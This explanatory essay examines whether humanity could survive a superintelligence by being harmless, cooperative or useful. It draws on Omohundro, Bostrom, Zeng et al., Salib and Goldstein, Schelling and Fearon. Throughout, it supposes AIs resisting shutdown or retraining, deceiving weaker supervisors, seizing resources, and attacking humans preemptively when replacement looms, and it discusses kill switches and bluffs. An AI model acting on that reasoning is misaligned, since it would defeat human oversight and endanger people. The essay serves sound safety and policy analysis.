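# Could humans survive a superior intelligence by becoming harmless, cooperative or valuable to it?

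## What the proposals ask of humans, and which dangers they address

A superior intelligence is an agent, artificial or not, that outperforms humanity at nearly every kind of thinking and could destroy it. When the agent is a machine, it is usually called a superintelligence. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most research on the danger from such an agent is about how people could give it the right goals or keep it under control. A smaller and more scattered literature is about whether people could change themselves so that it would have no reason to kill them, or some reason to keep them alive.

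The worry starts from a difference in power. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, compare humans facing a superintelligence with chimpanzees facing humans, because the weaker party could not negotiate. Visiting extraterrestrials would pose the same problem. They would almost certainly be far more advanced than humans, so the human future would depend on what they wanted. Machines could also gain their advantage quickly. An AI as skilled as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. If plenty of cheap computing power were already available, its copies could soon outnumber people.

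The proposals to change humans all depend on the possibility that humans could lose control to a superintelligence and still survive. They largely take the loss of control as given and try to prevent elimination, the killing of all or nearly all humans by a superior intelligence, whether deliberately or as a side effect. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) grants that loss of control need only mean that a superintelligence decides everything. However, one camp in the debate, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects that a superintelligence outside human control would be incompatible with human life.

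They have two aims. One is for humans to be no threat, so that the intelligence risks nothing by leaving them alone. The other is for humans to be worth preserving, so that it would lose something by killing them. Writers have suggested four means to these ends:

- Humans could adopt a cooperative ethic, a shared norm that forbids competing for dominance with other minds and asks for cooperation with them.
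- They could treat other minds as equals, weaker ones included, in the hope of the same treatment from above (I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, in Vernor Vinge's paraphrase, is to treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors).
- They could make themselves useful, and so have instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to someone else's goals.
- They could pursue human enhancement, raising their mental or moral capacities by genetic, medical or computing technology.

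The more familiar approach is to change the machine. Muehlhauser and Bostrom want its builders to write humane values into its goals, and they consider confinement, such as cutting it off from the internet, only as an extra precaution. Confinement requires humans to outwit a superhuman intelligence. It also protects them only until a less careful team, probably not far behind, builds a similar machine and releases it.

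Training has a related weakness. Developers now shape AI systems partly by having people judge their output. Zeng and colleagues argue that this must fail once people can no longer judge the output, and that a weaker AI supervising a stronger one may not notice that the stronger one is deceiving it. They conclude that human values, too, must be able to change. They still want people to oversee AI and make the ultimate decisions, so for them changing humans is a supplement to control. For writers who expect control to fail outright, it is closer to a last resort, and a more difficult one because it has to work on an intelligence whose goals nobody chose.

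### Why unlike goals lead to like dangers

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the classic account of what a superior intelligence would want, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot whose utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it) rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

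Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, goes through the steps. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot is a future in which it wins no chess, so the robot acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes that a particular roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the further subgoal of stopping him permanently. Nothing in the utility function counts against murder. The robot also plays better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Agents in general, Omohundro writes, will be motivated to obtain what others hold by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. (Trade is on that list, which matters to anyone who hopes to survive by being useful.)

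In the AGI-08 Talk, Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and observes that having more of them helps with almost any goal, so the argument isn't limited to chess. It also doesn't require the AI to be malicious. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a recent restatement of the argument, compares such an AI to a chess program that crushes its opponent without feeling competitive.

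In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant mind might care only about the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these goals because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any such urge, because filing serves most of what they want.

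An agent with a modest final goal may still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count, and then to check that the first check was right. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent continues as long as using the resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

Critics have attacked several parts of Omohundro's argument. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to think about plugs or banks. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and the actions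 of such a system can affect its plug.

*AI prediction case study 5* questions the evidence for the drives. Omohundro cited the human appetite for self-improvement, but many people lack it and many reject high-powered careers, which should count as evidence against his claim. The paper also identifies a key assumption, that an AI will want to restate its goals as a utility function. These are fair objections to the claim that every advanced mind will have the drives. But for someone planning for an intelligence that nobody controls, it is enough that many of the minds that might arrive would have them, since nobody can choose to get one that doesn't.

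### Four reasons for elimination

Self-preservation gives a superior intelligence a reason to eliminate humans, because they might harm it. This may be called the threat motive. The obvious harm is unplugging it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post about an AI wholly indifferent to humanity, adds that people who have built one powerful AI could build another, which might be a serious rival even if the people themselves are not. To be harmless, humans would therefore have to lay down their weapons and also be unable, or reliably unwilling, to make new minds that could fight.

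The resource motive is an AI's reason to eliminate humans for the matter, energy or space they use. It can also give rise to the threat motive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that an AI that wanted what people live on would correctly recognise that they did not want it taken, and would therefore count them as a threat. Peaceful intentions would not prevent this, because even peaceful people would object to being starved. Bostrom mentions both motives in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Proposals that humans become harmless address the potential threat, but not the AI's interest in humans as resources.

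An AI could also eliminate humans as a side effect of some other project. A reader replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, but that developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a great many people. The reader also guesses that keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. People would then die because the AI did not accept that delay or had never considered the matter.

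The remaining possibility is that the intelligence judges, on moral grounds, that the world would be better without humans or that their interests deserve no protection. Muehlhauser and Bostrom discuss the suggestion that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral, so humans would have no standing to complain when it disregarded their "primitive values". They reject the inference as anthropomorphism, since intelligence can serve any goal. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, nevertheless counts moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them, among four directions from which to probe that framework for weaknesses. Bostrom argues that even if such facts exist and would move anyone who fully grasped them, an extremely intelligent mind could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

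If any goal can accompany high intelligence, a superior intelligence would not inevitably judge humans morally, but it could. It might have a strict moral code, perhaps one its builders gave it on purpose. If it cared about all sentient beings, it might judge humans by how they treat animals or machines. The proposal to treat other minds as equals most directly addresses this danger.

### What each proposal would have to change

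An inequality helps to keep these reasons apart. It is this reference's own accounting device and comes from none of the authors. A superior intelligence that weighs its options spares humans if

V + E > R + pL

where V is what their survival is worth to it, E is the cost of eliminating them, R is the value of the resources they use, p is the chance that they harm it, and L is its loss if they do. The derivation is short. By sparing humans the intelligence gets V and bears an expected loss of pL, which comes to V − pL. By eliminating them it gets R and pays E, which comes to R − E. Sparing them is the better choice when V − pL exceeds R − E, and moving the minus signs across gives the inequality.

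Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already framed the question as a comparison of this sort, between what an AI expects from cooperation and what it expects from aggression, allowing that the aggression might fail. (In the inequality, the risk of failure is part of E.)

Suppose, as an invented example, that V = 1, E = 2, R = 4, p = 0.1 and L = 50. All of these except p are in the units the intelligence uses to measure its own success. The expected harm pL is then 5.

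| Case | V + E | R + pL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are | 3 | 9 | elimination |
| Cooperative ethic, believed (p falls to 0.01) | 3 | 4.5 | elimination |
| Usefulness only (V rises to 3) | 5 | 9 | elimination |
| Cooperative ethic and usefulness together | 5 | 4.5 | survival |
| Cooperative ethic, but resources matter little (R = 1) | 3 | 1.5 | survival |

A cooperative ethic can help only by lowering the intelligence's own estimate of p, so it has no effect if humans sincerely hold it but the intelligence doesn't believe they do. Even an ethic that humans follow perfectly and the intelligence fully believes can only reduce pL to zero, and the condition for survival is then V + E > R. If humans are harmless but have no other value to the intelligence (V = 0), they survive only if killing them would take more effort than their resources are worth.

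Being useful to the intelligence raises V, but V can fall again. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates because cooperation yields more decimals of pi would turn on humans as soon as it expected more decimals from destroying them. Treating other minds as equals also aims at V, in the hope that the intelligence will value humans for their own sake, or at least will not judge them in a way that makes V negative. Enhancement is harder to classify because cleverer humans might be better partners (a higher V) and harder to kill (a higher E), but they would also be more dangerous, which raises p and L. Moral enhancement would aim to lower p.

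None of the four is mainly an attempt to lower R, although an ethic could in principle ask people to use less. Shulman suggests that builders could reduce R by making systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. E need not depend on weapons. Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's firm, suggested in a 2009 abstract that a weaker party could make itself so complicated that a stronger one would waste resources trying to model it. This relies on the standard conjecture in computer science that some problems are much easier to pose than to solve, and it appears to allow some weaker entities to coexist with stronger ones.

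The device is limited to agents that weigh the downsides of their actions, which a mind built around fixed rules, or one with no stable utility function, might not do. It allows only two options, although an intelligence worried about p could disarm or confine people without killing them. It also treats the intelligence as alone, and Bostrom concedes that powerful rivals complicate an agent's reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

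Side effects are the danger that the five terms fit worst. If the intelligence considers whether to keep the Earth livable, the month of delay counts as part of R. If it never considers this, it makes no decision about humans that the terms could influence, and people who had made themselves entirely harmless would die along with everyone else.

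## A binding ethic of cooperation

A promise to cooperate lowers a superintelligence's estimate of the danger from humans only if something holds people to the promise. Some proposals for a cooperative ethic are lists of moral principles, which depend on conscience and upbringing. Others rely on law, with courts that can punish people who don't comply. The moral proposals work only if the AI becomes good, or at least cares how humans treat it, while the legal ones need it only to follow its own interests intelligently.

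### Duties for humans and for machines

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2025) sets out rules for a future society with at least nine forms of life, including animals, plants, digital copies of people and artificial minds. The artificial minds with their own duties are superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reaches the human level in every cognitive ability). Unlike today's AI, both count as living things in this scheme and are to help revise the rules.

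| Who has the duties | What the duties are |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Take natural intelligence as a model and fit into human society; develop consciousness; develop emotions; match or surpass human empathy and altruism; avoid harming humans or standing by while they come to harm; respect privacy; avoid bias against humans; help people who want to transform themselves; follow common morality; obey laws and other constraints; protect their own existence without endangering others |
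| Humans | Respect life, including artificial life; do nothing to other minds that they would not want done to themselves; respect the privacy of AI; avoid prejudice against higher intelligences; check the minds they create; adapt the law to a mixed society |
| Both | Respect each other's values, rights and autonomy; respect different kinds and levels of intelligence; cooperate and reconcile conflicting interests; build mutual trust; protect the environment and seek forms of coexistence that benefit everyone |

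Respect for life is the human duty that bears most directly on the threat motive. It forbids humans to endanger the survival of AGI or superintelligence for humanity's own benefit, unless the existence of such systems poses an extreme existential risk to humans. The exception is understandable, since few people would promise not to defend their lives, but it removes most of the protection the duty offers. A superintelligence whose goals nobody chose is more or less by definition an extreme risk to humans, so people would remain free to attack the kind of mind the duty was supposed to reassure. They would presumably also decide when the risk had become extreme.

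The duty to respect an AI's privacy similarly lapses if the AI poses an actual challenge to human safety. The list gives AIs no matching exception. An AI may protect its existence only in ways that don't endanger humans, and it loses even that protection if it breaks the law and a legal decision goes against its survival. A superintelligence that cared about fairness could reasonably object to this, and even one that didn't would notice that humans had kept their right to attack.

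Zeng and colleagues, who build their paper on these principles, argue that humans would have to change as well as machines. They expect a superintelligence to be able and willing to revise the values people gave it, and to want things for itself, such as privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They see no reason for it to settle on values that put humans first, since humans might no longer be the most intelligent species. Its attitude to humans would depend largely on what it had learned from the data they supplied, the way they lived with the rest of nature and the way they treated AI. The two sides would therefore have to work out new values together, and humans would have to give up some of their old ones, including the belief that humans come first.

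This argument has three weaknesses. A superintelligence might not revise its values at all, because a mind that judges a proposed change by its present values will usually count losing them as a disadvantage. If it did revise them, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that its intelligence would not push the revision towards harmony with humans or any other particular outcome. And the more freedom it has to discard what humans taught it, the less reason there is to expect a good human example to have a lasting influence.

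Zeng, Lu and Sun argue that a superintelligence would surpass humans in every cognitive ability, so it would likely surpass them in empathy and altruism too. But a being can understand what another feels without caring about it, and Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that an AI could use its grasp of other minds to deceive and manipulate people. They want developers to give AI a sense of self and a capacity for empathy early on, much as adults raise a child, and they stress that this has to happen while AI is still controllable. That may be sensible, but it means that the human half of the ethic helps only if the technical half has already succeeded.

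They more or less concede this. They write that if humans adapted, a superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with them, but that this would not guarantee harmony. Cooperation fails if either humans or the AI fail to do their part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans have a 90% chance of doing their part and the AI has an independent 20% chance of doing its part. The chance that both do is 18%. If humans were certain to do their part, that chance would rise only to 20%.

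It is less clear that failure on the human side would have to be fatal. If builders gave a superintelligence humane values, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom propose, it could spare people who had not changed at all. To show that human change is necessary, Zeng and colleagues would need to show that such values could not last without it. Their reason for thinking so is the prediction about value revision, which was already in doubt.

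Principles like these are also hard to make binding. They can shape education and eventually legislation, but a superintelligence would want to know what the least cooperative laboratory or army was going to do, and it would learn little about that from a code those groups can ignore.

### Living with a power that nobody controls

Post-singularity symbiosis is a proposed field of research that, unlike the plan to raise AI well, does not assume that humans have some control at the start. (The singularity is the point after which machines more intelligent than humans determine what happens.) The field's premises are that a superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, and that whichever one survives will want to maintain its own software and hardware. Within those limits, humans should keep as many of their present values as they can. The proposal allows that someone may find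 a method of control, in which case the research would go unused.

It has three areas of research. In the first, researchers would study the motives of superintelligence, for instance by simulating societies of artificial agents to see whether concern for all intelligent life emerges. They would also try to estimate when humans would stop being useful. The second area is guiding a superintelligence towards such concern and continuing to communicate with it, perhaps through an intermediate AI modelled on the human brain. The third is strengthening humans, which covers education, institutions and resilience as well as enhancement.

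The field also has a draft set of ten survival principles. Under these principles, people should study AI and adapt to it, cultivate abilities it may lack, and build a decentralised society that no single AI can dominate. They should protect human dignity and rights, become better at recovering from shocks, and hand down their culture. They should also treat AI as a partner, plan for the long term, respect human diversity, and behave ethically, which includes not misusing AI.

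Most of this advice applies only if a superintelligence has already decided to keep humans alive. Of the ten principles, the ones about partnership and ethical behaviour come closest to giving it a reason to do so. The proposal for guidance has a deeper problem, because anyone who could reliably steer a superintelligence towards universal concern would have solved a good part of the control problem, which the field assumes to be unsolvable. A defender would have to argue that weak influence is easier than control. That may be right, but nobody knows how much weak influence would help.

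Part of the programme also works against the rest. It raises the possibility of building switches that would disable electronics worldwide with an electromagnetic pulse, and of bluffing about having other kill switches. It warns that such measures could destroy trust, and they very likely would. In the inequality from the previous section, a real switch raises both p (the chance that humans do harm) and L (the loss if they do), while partnership is supposed to lower p. The bluff would have to fool a mind that has already outwitted everyone who tried to control it.

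If control is hopeless, the problem begins to look political. The task is then to find a way for agents that can hurt each other to coexist peacefully, as rival states try to do. There is a philosophical case for seeing the problem this way from the start. On this view, researchers who ask how to control a superintelligence rely on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and their efforts could cause the catastrophe they fear. Omohundro's chess robot gives this worry some support, since the robot turns on the roboticist only because it expects him to keep trying to unplug it.

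But the robot would still want money and computing power if the roboticist went home. A political settlement also needs each side to remain vulnerable to the other. If people gave up trying to control a superintelligence they could no longer hurt, they would be relying on its goodwill, and there would be little left to negotiate.

### Why each side would attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, state the political view more precisely. They consider AIs that have some goals in conflict with human goals, can reason about what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning too powerful for humans to reliably control but not powerful enough to reliably overpower humanity. They think even some superintelligences could fall into this range.

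The conflict starts with property law. An AI today belongs to the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. If an AI's goals overlapped with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%, the owner would want to do so. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to resist. If it did, police and governments would side with the owner, so the AI would have to contend with humans in general. The company would get the benefits of the shutdown, while other people would bear most of the risk of retaliation.

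Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to a game with two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that stops AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Each side would aim to disable the other permanently, because anything less would invite a counterattack. The first number in each cell below is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

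| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for both than if they had cooperated. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone).

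The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives the fighting, that fighting destroys resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

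This is a problem for a purely moral ethic. If humans lay down their weapons and nothing else changes, their payoff falls from 1,000 to zero, because even an AI that knows they sincerely mean to leave it alone gains 2,000 by attacking. That gain depends on the AI having a resource motive. If it had only the threat motive, its payoff for attacking peaceful humans would fall from 5,000 to below the 3,000 it gets from mutual peace. Peace would then be a stable outcome, and a credible ethic could bring it about.

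Threats of legal punishment don't help either, as Salib and Goldstein point out. An AI that already expects shutdown has nothing further to lose.

### Why protecting an AI's welfare would not be enough

An obvious way to treat AIs better is to give them rights against the worst treatment, such as a right not to be deleted or a right to keep their goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this, an uncooperative human exploits an obedient AI but no longer destroys it. An AI that expects exploitation gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans then get 3,500 from exploiting it and 3,000 from leaving it alone, so they exploit it, and the outcome is peaceful but rather ugly.

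It is also fragile. If attacking an unresisting opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no set of protections can fix it. The AI will obey only if it receives more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, which exceeds the 3,999 available.

The AI also has reason to expect that humans will eventually go back on any improvement in its treatment, especially if the balance of power shifts, because each improvement requires them to give something up. Salib and Goldstein mention factory farming as a sign of how little people will sacrifice to spare other beings suffering. They object to welfare rights as a means of keeping humans safe, but allow that an AI's welfare might matter morally in its own right.

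They also note an odd consequence of the model, which is that humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If they grew kinder and let it pursue its own goals, its best reply would be to attack and collect 5,000. Zeng and colleagues would draw nearly the opposite lesson, since they want people to show AI the respect that they hope to receive from it. The disagreement depends on what kind of mind the AI has. The AI in the game has no gratitude or morals, so kindness only gives it a chance to attack. If developers had managed to build empathy into it, kindness might do some good, but the AI's payoffs would then be different too.

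### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make enforceable contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them, all of which corporations can already do. This kind of law doesn't require the parties to share values. A court can hold a buyer and a seller to their bargain even though the two usually want different things.

In their example, a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3, so both would gain. Without enforcement, though, each would do best to take what the other offers and hand over nothing, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever cheats pay damages and costs, both do better by keeping the bargain. In the same way, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Property rights would let it keep what it earns, and the right to sue would stop people from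 extracting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

The law can enforce a long series of small bargains between humans and AIs, and the hope is that the series becomes too valuable to give up. It could not enforce a single contract not to eliminate each other, because if the AI broke it, there would be no court, and possibly no person, left to enforce it.

Game theory has a standard result on when repetition makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that two players face the same prisoner's dilemma over and over. The letters are the usual ones and have nothing to do with those in the previous section:

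- T, the temptation, is what a player gets by betraying a partner who cooperates.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both betray.
- δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It can also include the chance that there will be a next round at all.

Suppose too that each player cooperates until the other betrays, and never cooperates again after that. Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Betraying now brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

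δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. A player who values the next round at half of the present one, or more, has no reason to betray. (The payoffs in the attack game are a thousand times larger and would give the same answer.)

This result depends on the victim surviving to retaliate in the next round, which a successful attack prevents. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and their model of peace works differently. Each bargain is worth 3 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner brings 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, more than the attack would have brought. The prospect of losing future trade deters an attack without anyone having to retaliate.

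There is decent evidence that trade calms conflict between groups of people, which gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on states counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But these groups all needed much the same things to live and could still hurt one another, which may not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

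### When one attack ends the game

The figure of 1,667 depends on assumptions that favour peace. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds. That holds only if the discount factor, δ, is very close to 1. An endless series of bargains worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.999, the total is 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will raise it to 5,000. For trade to beat attack, δ must exceed 1 − 3/5,000, or 0.9994, far above the 0.5 required in the ordinary repeated game.

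This condition is easier to meet the more often the two sides trade. With one bargain a day, an AI could discount gains a year away by about 20% and still prefer peace. With one a week, it could discount them by only about 3%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, which would relax the condition much further, and gains that grew over time would help too. But δ also includes the risk that trade stops. Even an AI with unlimited patience would attack if it put the chance of trade ending at more than about 1 in 1,667 per round, for example because it expected a new government to cancel its rights.

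They also set the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks. An AI that traded peacefully for a thousand rounds and then attacked would in effect forfeit the 3,000 it had earned. It seems more natural to let the AI keep those earnings, but then past trade gives it no reason to hold off. To stay peaceful, it would have to expect another 5,000 from future trade at every moment. The payoff from attacking may also grow over time, because trade enriches both sides and leaves more for the winner to take.

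Salib and Goldstein accept that peace in their model also requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew which bargain would be the last, each would prefer to attack instead, since an attack brings 5,000 and the bargain brings 3. Knowing this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the present. They argue that trade could go on for a very long time, because even an AI that was better than humans at everything might find it worthwhile to leave some work to them. But an AI that could predict when human work would stop being worth paying for would know roughly when trade would end, and might then have the same reason to attack early.

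Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more than attack. Rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and attacking is best if it attacks. Salib and Goldstein note that mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium. Their payoffs also determine how confident a player must be that the other side will trade. If p is now that probability and C is the total value of trading, trading is the better choice when pC ≥ 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which rearranges to p ≥ 1,000/(C − 4,000).

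| Bargains expected | Total value of trading | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | about 4% |

When trade is worth only slightly more than attack, each side needs to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. They can cooperate despite serious doubts only when the expected gains are much larger. Salib and Goldstein think legislation could provide some of that confidence, because publicly granting AIs rights would show that humans expected to gain more from peace and meant to act on it.

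Legislation could also help because humans don't act as one player, although the two-player game treats them as one. A company that switches off an unsatisfactory system is doing something routine, but in the game this counts as an attack. A moral code would have to persuade every such company, whereas a law could have courts stop them. Salib and Goldstein see the law's main use as coordinating millions of people who act independently. They add that legal change is slow, so it would be unwise to wait until an AI is strong enough to bargain.

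The bargain Salib and Goldstein propose would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, because an AI could use any of these to gain power quickly or without anyone noticing. Secrecy would also be dangerous in itself, since wars often begin when two sides misjudge each other's strength. Zeng, Lu and Sun, by contrast, make respect for an AI's privacy a human duty, though a conditional one. An AI would presumably prefer their version. Salib and Goldstein would also tie an AI's rights to duties, so that it could lose its contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Punishment would deter an AI that had something to lose, at least while humans were still strong enough to carry it out.

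Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples helps show why that last condition matters for the whole arrangement. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so any settlement that gives both more than 40% is better for both. If we change the numbers so that the AI wins 99% of the time and the war destroys only 1%, the AI can expect about 98% from fighting, and humans could keep at most about 2% in a settlement. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to win with trivial losses, and with nothing to gain from human work, would have no reason to trade.

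## Why a promise of harmlessness might not be believed

People can sincerely promise to be harmless and still give a superior intelligence no good reason to believe them. If they will have a strong motive to break the promise later, and nobody can make them keep it, a careful listener has to prepare for them to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to a fight, but at least one of them will have reason to abandon the bargain and nothing to stop it. They lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

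### Fear of being attacked first

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) opens a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling asked whether small fears can multiply in this way between two players who calculate correctly, a question he had first taken up in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

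Schelling's answer is mostly no. In his main example, each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one launches a surprise attack, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. Neither player wants war for its own sake. Schelling then adds a probability, known to both players, that a player will attack anyway, whether irrationally, by accident, or because it secretly prefers to.

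P is the probability that a player's opponent will attack even if it has nothing to fear. Attacking brings the player 0.5 if the opponent holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth 0.5(1 − P). Waiting brings 1 if the opponent holds back and −0.5 if it doesn't, so it is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P. Waiting is therefore better as long as P is below 0.5. If this is true of both players, neither attacks out of fear, and since both can work this out, neither has to worry about what the other fears. If either player's probability is above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and attacks too.

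So there is no gradual spiral between calculating players. Schelling does find one when he assumes that players shoot from nervousness, each becoming more likely to fire as the other looks more frightened. Humans probably fit that description better than a superintelligence would, and an AI that knew how human commanders behave in a crisis would have to account for their nervousness in its estimate of P.

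This is fairly good news for a cooperative ethic, because people wouldn't have to be perfectly trustworthy. They would only have to bring the AI's estimate of P under the limit. But the limit depends on the payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5 (and being its victim correspondingly worse), the AI would attack at any P above 10%. If the attack were worth more than peace, as it is in Salib and Goldstein's attack game, no degree of trustworthiness would be enough.

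### Fighting before the balance shifts

Schelling's players don't grow stronger or weaker. A side that is becoming weaker relative to the other may have a motive to attack now, before its position gets worse, which is called a preventive attack. The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humans could expect to win 60% of whatever is at stake by fighting an AI now, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% in the war. Humans would end up with 50% and the AI with 30%. If humans wait, the AI will grow stronger and they can expect to hold only 20%, so they do better by fighting. Yet a permanent division of 55% for humans and 45% for the AI would be better for both than war. The AI would gladly promise this today, but once it had become much stronger, nothing would force it to keep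 the promise.

Fearon's model shows why the AI may be unable to prevent war by giving humans more in advance. The two sides divide the same stakes again in every round, and δ is the discount factor, as before. If δ is 0.9, all the rounds together are worth ten times the first. With the numbers above, war now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 times the first round's stakes to humans. In the first round, the AI can offer them at most all the stakes, which are worth 1. From the second round on, humans would win a war only 20% of the time, so the AI will leave them just enough to keep them from fighting. That is 20% minus the 10% they would lose by fighting, or a tenth of each later round, which adds up to 0.9. Humans therefore get at most 1.9 from peace, compared with 5 from war.

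In general, a preventive attack pays when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is what war costs the declining side. Here the left-hand side is 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 and the right-hand side is 0.01.

Fearon stresses that each side in the model knows exactly what the other wants. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Showing an AI that humans bear it no ill will might therefore not be enough to reassure it, since people with no ill will might still fight to keep half the world. An ethic would have to make them prefer keeping 20% to killing for 50%, and the AI would have to believe that they would still feel that way once they were left with 20%.

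Fearon's main illustration is the start of the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia would grow strong enough to do as it liked in the Balkans, at the expense of their Austrian ally. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. (Fearon doubts that this alone produced the war. He thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.)

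Simon Goldstein, who co-created the attack game, applies the same theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He gives several reasons to expect a large shift of power towards AI. Performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because a gradual shift gives the two sides more opportunity to adjust their bargain. Humans might attack before the shift, or the AI might foresee this and attack first. So even an AI that had no current quarrel with humans could fear that their declining power would tempt them to attack.

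The same reasoning applies to an AI that is losing power relative to humans. If it expects its owner to replace it with a model that has different goals, as in Salib and Goldstein's example, it has a reason to act while it is still running, even if its chances of success are poor. AIs as a group may be gaining power relative to humanity while any particular AI is a few months from retirement, so both motives could be present at once.

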